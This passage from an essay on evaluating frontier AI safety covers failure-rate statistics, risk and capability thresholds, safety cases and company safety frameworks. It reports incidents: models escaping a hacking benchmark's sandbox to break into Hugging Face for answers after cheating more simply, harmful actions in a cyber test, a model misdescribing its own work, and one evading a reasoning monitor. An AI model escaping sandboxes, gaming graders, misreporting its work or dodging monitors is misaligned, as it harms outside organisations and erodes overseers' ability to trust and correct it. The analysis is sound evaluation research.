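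In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to get the benchmark's solutions. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this case, in which an agent found its own way onto the internet, with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

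A model that copies the solutions can get a high score without being able to do the tasks, but the break-in didn't raise any scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had correct answers from an easier form of cheating. They continued because they expected the grader to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't. The easier cheating is therefore the clearer warning that scores can overstate what a model can do.

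The score can also understate a model's risk. A score out of 898 doesn't show whether a model can break out of a company's network, which matters much more for a release decision.

The choice of tasks probably contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages came from those 198. Hard tasks leave room to measure progress, but a model also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

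Sealing the environment protects outsiders and also improves internal validity, because it prevents outside help from affecting the score. Active Site blocked AI tools in its control group for the same reason. A network can be both realistic and sealed, but someone has to check that the seal works.

### Accidental evidence about the real world

OpenAI concluded that abilities previously seen in simulated attacks also apply in real settings. That seems right, because the models defeated real defences that no evaluator had weakened. As proof that a model can do something, the incident has far better external validity than a benchmark.

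It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. In their tests, both companies told the models to hack something and ran them without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and its safeguards would add protection.

Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described some part of the situation as fake, and this time it was correct. The rebuilt test therefore lacked the real systems that had made the original so informative.

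The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in another of Anthropic's rebuilt scenarios, though it sometimes reached outside the deliberately weakened sandbox that Help Net Security described.

Evaluators can learn from such accidents, but they can't responsibly plan them. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test.

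### When learning from deployment is defensible

Kasneci and Kasneci think safety depends on whether errors stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable. This suggests that a release meant partly as a test is defensible when the possible harm is small, the developer can detect it quickly, and somebody can reverse it.

The first two conditions work together. The expected number of harmful cases before a developer withdraws a model is:

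harm rate × uses per day × days until withdrawal

If a model causes harm once in 100,000 uses and people use it a million times a day, a developer who takes 30 days to notice and act will allow about 300 cases, while one who takes two days will allow about 20. Three hundred wrong refunds of ten dollars each may be tolerable, but 20 exposures of somebody's medical records are too many. A low average harm doesn't rule out a rare disaster, so the worst plausible case has to be small too.

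Cutting off access to a model is easier than undoing its effects. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face incident and restricted access to it. Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, then restored it for some organisations. The public repository removed Mythos 5's harmful software in under an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Their owners can replace stolen passwords, but they can't make stolen data private again.

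Developers can keep more errors reversible by limiting what an agent may do. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. A shop's refund agent could start with small refunds and get a higher limit as its record improves. Good behaviour with small refunds is only modest evidence of good behaviour with large ones, because large refunds give fraudsters more reason to attack.

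Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model. Other people hold copies, and they can remove the safety training and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Offering the model as a hosted service first would give some evidence about ordinary use, but not about the versions that others will make later.

Open weights also have benefits. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in, Hugging Face's security team was already using its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Such benefits may justify publishing a model's weights, but the safety evidence has to be good enough before release, and it should include tests of copies that evaluators have retrained to remove the safeguards.

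## How much evidence is enough to accept a model?

At best, a safety test before release finds no failures. The model may still fail in use, and a short calculation shows how often.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on every trial and the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean test:

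(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If people use the model in similar ways a million times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day or never, and nobody can tell which from the test alone.

The bound assumes that the developer runs the test only once. If the developer runs the whole test ten times with fresh prompts and publishes the best run, a model with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of completing at least one run without a failure.

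One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and about 4,750 trials with one failure would bring it back to 0.1%.

### What the bound takes for granted

Test prompts are seldom independent. Developers often write many of them from a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, in which m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template:

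effective number of trials ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

Evaluators also have to say what they count as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. A reader can work out the failure rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

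*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds similar problems in developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Neither number can go directly into the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials may not mean zero failures, since 14 failures in 3,000 also round to 0%.

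The most important assumption is that the trials resemble real use. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but common in real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate after release. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Those requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Reweighting can correct for a known difference in the mix of uses, but it can't reveal failures on requests that the test left out.

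### Forecasting failures that never appeared

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use far fewer trials by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure.

In one method, researchers use a test on a small set of prompts to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. For each test prompt, they estimate the chance p that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour, then convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given threshold falls in roughly a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest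 score in the larger set.

Forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 prompts, made from 900 test prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a tenfold error could easily change a release decision. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and the forecasts covered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

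Measuring the risk of a single prompt requires running it many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 replies for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. About 5.5% of replies were failures even at a temperature of zero, while estimates of the failure rate based on a few replies were close to zero. Repetition is a good way to find risky prompts, but 3,000 different prompts give a better bound on the average failure rate than 30 prompts run 100 times each, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

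### From a bound to a decision

Whether a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. Let p be the chance of failure per use, H the harm from one failure and B the benefit of one use, with H and B in the same units. A simple rule is to release the model if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit:

p × H < B, so the highest acceptable failure rate is B/H

Suppose two parties agree that B is 10. One puts the harm at 1,000 and the other at 100,000. They look at the same 3,000 clean trials:

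| | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Decision if real use resembles the test (bound of 0.1%) | Release | Don't release |
| Decision if real use fails 20 times as often (bound of 2%) | Don't release | Don't release |

A factor of 20 is plausible, since OpenAI's replays underestimated calculator hacking by about that much. If both parties knew the factor was 20, more testing could still satisfy them. The first would need 6,000 clean trials and the second 600,000. If they have no idea how large the factor is, no number of trials will be enough.

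Both parties cautiously compared their limits with the upper bound. The rule is about expected harm, so strictly it requires an average over the possible failure rates. If a party started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its average after 3,000 clean trials would be about 0.033%. Multiplying that by 20 gives 0.67%, so the party that puts the harm at 1,000 would release the model after all. Using the upper bound adds a safety margin on top of the value chosen for H. There may be good reasons for a margin, but the party should state it separately. Europe's regulators failed to do this with the allowance for measurement error in car emissions.

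Kaur's own rule accounts for the harm of delay and what people believed before the test. L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to needlessly delay an acceptable one. Release makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. If L is 100 and the odds start even, the test has to reduce them a hundredfold. This takes 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, or about 9,200 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. Starting with odds of 1 to 10 that the model is unsafe would halve the number of trials needed.

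A skilled red team can sometimes provide this evidence with less testing. Suppose its campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each attempt builds on the last. To estimate the 90% figure, though, the developer has to try the red team on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the red team succeeded against them.

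None of these rules gives values for B, H or L, and who is entitled to choose those values is a separate question. The rules also add up gains and losses across everyone, although the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it harms.

### Can evaluators leave the values to somebody else?

Philosophers of science have disputed since at least the 1950s whether an evaluator can report the facts and stay out of arguments about harm.

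Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments to accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

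Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to monkeys but too low for a doctor to give it to children. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would still be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

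This is good advice for many AI evaluations. A company that translates restaurant menus and a hospital that drafts prescriptions can compare the same failure rate with different limits. The advice works less well for a general release, which is a single decision made for everybody, including people who never use the model.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's view. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. An evaluator can give a range instead of a single probability, but still has to decide how wide to make it.

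Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives a more damaging answer to Jeffrey. She argues that scientists risk harmful mistakes long before they have a probability to report, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Her best example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The last time, in 1990, seven experts couldn't agree and settled cases by majority vote.

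A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide of rat liver healthy makes dioxin look safer and risks too little regulation, while calling them all cancerous risks too much. Pathologists can normally avoid this problem by not knowing which rats received dioxin, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell. Their judgements had consequences, because Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count. Officials who saw only the final estimate could not have corrected for those judgements.

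AI evaluators face the same choice with doubtful replies. Suppose 3,000 replies include six that only a strict reader would call harmful. A lenient scorer would report no failures and an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful replies, while a strict scorer would report six failures and a bound of about 0.4%. A party with a limit of 1% would release the model under either scorer, but a party with a limit of 0.2% would release it only under the lenient one.

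A follower of Jeffrey could reply that the evaluator should publish both counts, which is right when there are only a few such choices. But ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible results, and somebody has to pick the ones worth showing.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. The head of an AI company is likely to get a one-page summary that uses a word like "low" or "high", and whoever writes the summary has to decide what counts as "low".

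The most reasonable position is between Rudner's and Jeffrey's. An evaluator can leave B and H to others but can't avoid every judgement about which mistakes are worse, so they should point out the judgements that could change the decision.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

B/H is a simple risk threshold, a limit on how likely or how severe harm may be. Other industries have official risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep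 reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Abilities are much easier to test than risks. But a capability threshold that nobody has connected to a level of harm could be far too strict or far too loose. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold to help set it:

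1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and test each model against it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula for the second step:

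expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution to harm is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose society will tolerate an extra $10 million of damage a year from attacks on hospital computers. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, the model may raise their chance of success by at most one percentage point. The capability threshold is then the score on a hacking test at which experts expect a one-point rise. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, the permitted rise is only a tenth of a point, so the threshold must be lower.

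### Why direct estimates of risk are unreliable

A company could skip the capability threshold, estimate the risk just before release, and compare it with the limit. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on this yet. Few serious incidents have occurred, so the estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion, which are weakest for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers also don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

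The cyber estimates by Anterola and colleagues are very uncertain. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that cost by 1%, the same interval for the extra damage would run from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Most of their other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

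Errors also compound along a chain of steps, so two experts who differ slightly about each stage of an attack can differ greatly about whether the whole attack will succeed. A five-stage attack succeeds 33% of the time if each stage succeeds 80% of the time, and 59% of the time if each stage succeeds 90% of the time.

Whether a model seems safe enough also depends heavily on the comparison. A company could compare a world with its model to a world with no AI, or to one where rivals have already released similar models. The second comparison makes almost any release look harmless. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

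A limit can also become looser if someone divides up the risk. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for three dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total. An AI company that split biological risk into ten scenarios and allowed each one the full limit would raise the total risk it allows tenfold. Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't solve the problem, because industries and countries disagree widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

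Capability thresholds don't avoid these problems, because someone still has to estimate the risk to set them. But the company can make that estimate before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it is under less pressure to find the risk acceptable and outsiders have time to object. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform both the capability thresholds and the release decision without determining either.

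A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a level of harm. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the framework doesn't give a probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable.

### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether a failure bound, a capability test and a list of safeguards together justify accepting a model. Companies in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

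For the agent that pays refunds for small shops, the main claim might be that any shop can use it with acceptable risk. Four claims could support this: the agent sends money to the wrong person in fewer than one session in 1,000, the test sessions resembled real ones, a cap keeps each mistake small, and owners notice mistakes in time to reverse them. Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. If the main claim depends on all four, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

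Safeguards that back each other up can reduce risk more than one safeguard alone. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful replies, together they miss only 1%, provided their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same replies, the second filter adds nothing. A safety case that cites several safeguards should therefore include evidence that they fail for different reasons.

Many safety cases generalise from test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a new language model that does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions, which people have used safely for over a year. The developer infers that the new model is safe too. The strength of this inference depends on how well the tests represent and cover real use. It is weakest where the new model can do something the old ones couldn't, because their year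 of safe use provides no evidence about the new ability.

Engineers strengthen a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case whose main claim has a target of 1 in 10,000. One defeater it lists is that an AI system might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with humans would understate the risk. Another is that the target has no derivation and no assessment of how confident anyone should be that the system meets it. If the target is a failure rate per use, it suits somebody who thinks a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a use does good. Without a derivation, a reader can't tell whether anyone involved believes that.

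Attaching a level of confidence to each claim doesn't fully solve the problem. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate these figures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends writing down why each doubt was raised or dismissed and how serious it is, so a reviewer can check the reasoning.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require something similar for every evaluation that a developer uses to argue that a model is safe. The developer would publish its assumptions and justify them, and outside experts would review the justifications. For tests of dangerous abilities in an existing model, they list three main assumptions:

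- The evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because experts can work out what an attacker would try. They doubt that anyone can currently justify them when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, since the system might find a route that no expert thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. Developers who use warning signs in today's models to predict the dangers of future ones also assume that the signs will appear early enough to act on, which, according to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can yet show.

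Publishing the assumptions takes little effort and would help people who disagree. A developer that saw no failures in 3,000 trials could state that it assumed the prompts were independent, the scorer missed nothing, and real use would resemble the test. A reader who thinks the model fails five times as often in real use could then raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and compare it with their own limit.

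Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that development should stop if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want reviewers to be satisfied that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They don't say how high, so the reviewers would face Rudner's problem of deciding how bad a mistake would be. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and modest harms would set a much lower standard than Barnett and Thiergart would. The case for a strict standard is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, because the developer then can't correct a mistaken assumption after release.

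## Who sets the threshold for frontier AI today?

Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to judge whether a developer's assumptions hold. For frontier models, the most capable ones, the developer still does most of that judging. It chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough. Europe and the United States have added duties to publish, report and explain, but neither requires official approval before a model is released, although Europe requires it for a new type of car.

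Developers set out their rules in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind govern several of the most capable models.

### What makes a company act

All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four, which a model crosses if it can:

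- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems
- automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields, above all AI itself.

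The research threshold has been hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is the probable cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic, the company the threshold is meant to restrain, added that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That is a fair reading of "dramatic acceleration", but it means that AI could be doing much of the research without crossing this part of the threshold.

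The list has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking ability. One of the company's most cautious release decisions therefore wasn't based on a threshold in its main safety policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cyberattacks and has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to have such safeguards during development. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

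In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, met the Critical threshold. Without waiting for proof, it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. That is the cautious way to handle doubt, because a mistake delays the company's work instead of exposing the public to danger. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold.

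The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels.

### How much evidence the companies ask for

None of the three frameworks states what probability of catastrophe would be too high. In its framework, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle that question.

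Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy was more specific. It relied on tests chosen in advance and set rules such as how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities and how large a safety buffer to leave below a threshold. The company dropped these because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a good reason, since fixed benchmarks go out of date, but outsiders can no longer compare a result with a cutoff that the company set before seeing it.

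Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. Each report has to describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight main claims, much like a safety case. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

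Steele's point about summaries applies to these claims, because two readers could both accept "very unlikely" while one takes it to mean a 1 in 20 chance and the other a 1 in 1,000 chance. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken any claim based on good behaviour in tests.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. If it launches a model between reports, it must publish an extra risk analysis only if Anthropic itself judges the model significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed.

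OpenAI staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. Full safety cases remain an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers can't predict the way they can in aviation or nuclear power.

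Google DeepMind's framework also calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical level and leaves an internal body to decide whether the case is adequate.

### Who signs off, and who may change the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint board members. A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

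The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. Separate risk and audit departments exist to prevent this kind of arrangement, in which one person helps write a rule, applies it and interprets it. Anthropic has some protection against abuse. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

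OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a newer system in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement seems optional in at least some cases.

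The companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Between February and July 2026 the company rewrote its policy once and revised it four times. It publishes a log of the changes and the reasons for them, so readers can see, for example, that since July the company only has to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen it.

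OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the breach and to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. No new version seems to have appeared. The new rules could be stricter, and a framework from 2023 probably does fit current models badly. But when a company changes a limit just as its model approaches it, the public has to trust the company's motives.

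### Anthropic's change on pausing

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite on 24 February, and under the new policy, that promise is no longer unconditional.

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one stops to improve its safeguards while the rest carry on, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore split its old policy into two parts: what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone.

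Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

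Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival has weak or unknown safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Clear evidence of a comfortable lead will be rare, and so will strong evidence about every competitor's private safety work.

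The case for the change is strongest if a pause would let a more reckless developer take the lead. Anthropic conceded when it made the change that this situation "has not yet arisen". A defender could add that a promise the company expected to break under pressure was worth little, and that Anthropic is more honest about this in the new policy. The new policy also obliges Anthropic to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

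The main objection is the one Koessler and colleagues raised about comparisons with rivals, since every company can reason the same way. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take rivals into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind wrote that year that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

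Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule required it to. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described the company's voluntary steps. Mathur reports that these include moving the first stage of training for the next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

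The delay is evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which is when the old promise would have mattered. Because no published threshold triggered the delay, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic ends it for the right reasons.

### One model released, one held back

OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 show that a published threshold may have little to do with whether a company releases a model. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for telling the user what kind of work it had done. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*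 (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misdescribed its own actions.

In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also says the problem was hard to fix because there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which is a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it may also try to get past obstacles that are meant to stop it.

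In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead of a model it had held back for faults that its capability thresholds don't measure. Astra's system card, which Zvi quotes, places it at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest OpenAI has published, and at the High threshold for biological and chemical dangers. Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

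OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards rather than a ban, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with the strongest safeguards it had used. A very capable model with good safeguards may well be safer than a less capable one that doesn't follow its instructions.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems similar to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor of its written reasoning.

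Suppose GPT-6.1 gave a misleading report in 3% of sessions and GPT-6.2 does so in 2%. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI's limit was 2.5%, but if it was 1%, the company lowered its standard within two months. Jain's statement included neither the rates nor the limit, so readers cannot tell from it whether the decisions were consistent.

Commercial pressure makes that trust harder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI faced the same pressure in September and still held back GPT-6.1, just before its annual developer conference. That decision was costly and deserves some credit.

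### Decisions that come before release

A release threshold doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since moved some of its decisions earlier. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the speed of development to the state of the company's safeguards, and the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning. In September it stopped training its most advanced models. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we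 have additional safeguards". Bloomberg reports that training restarted after OpenAI cut the models off from the internet.

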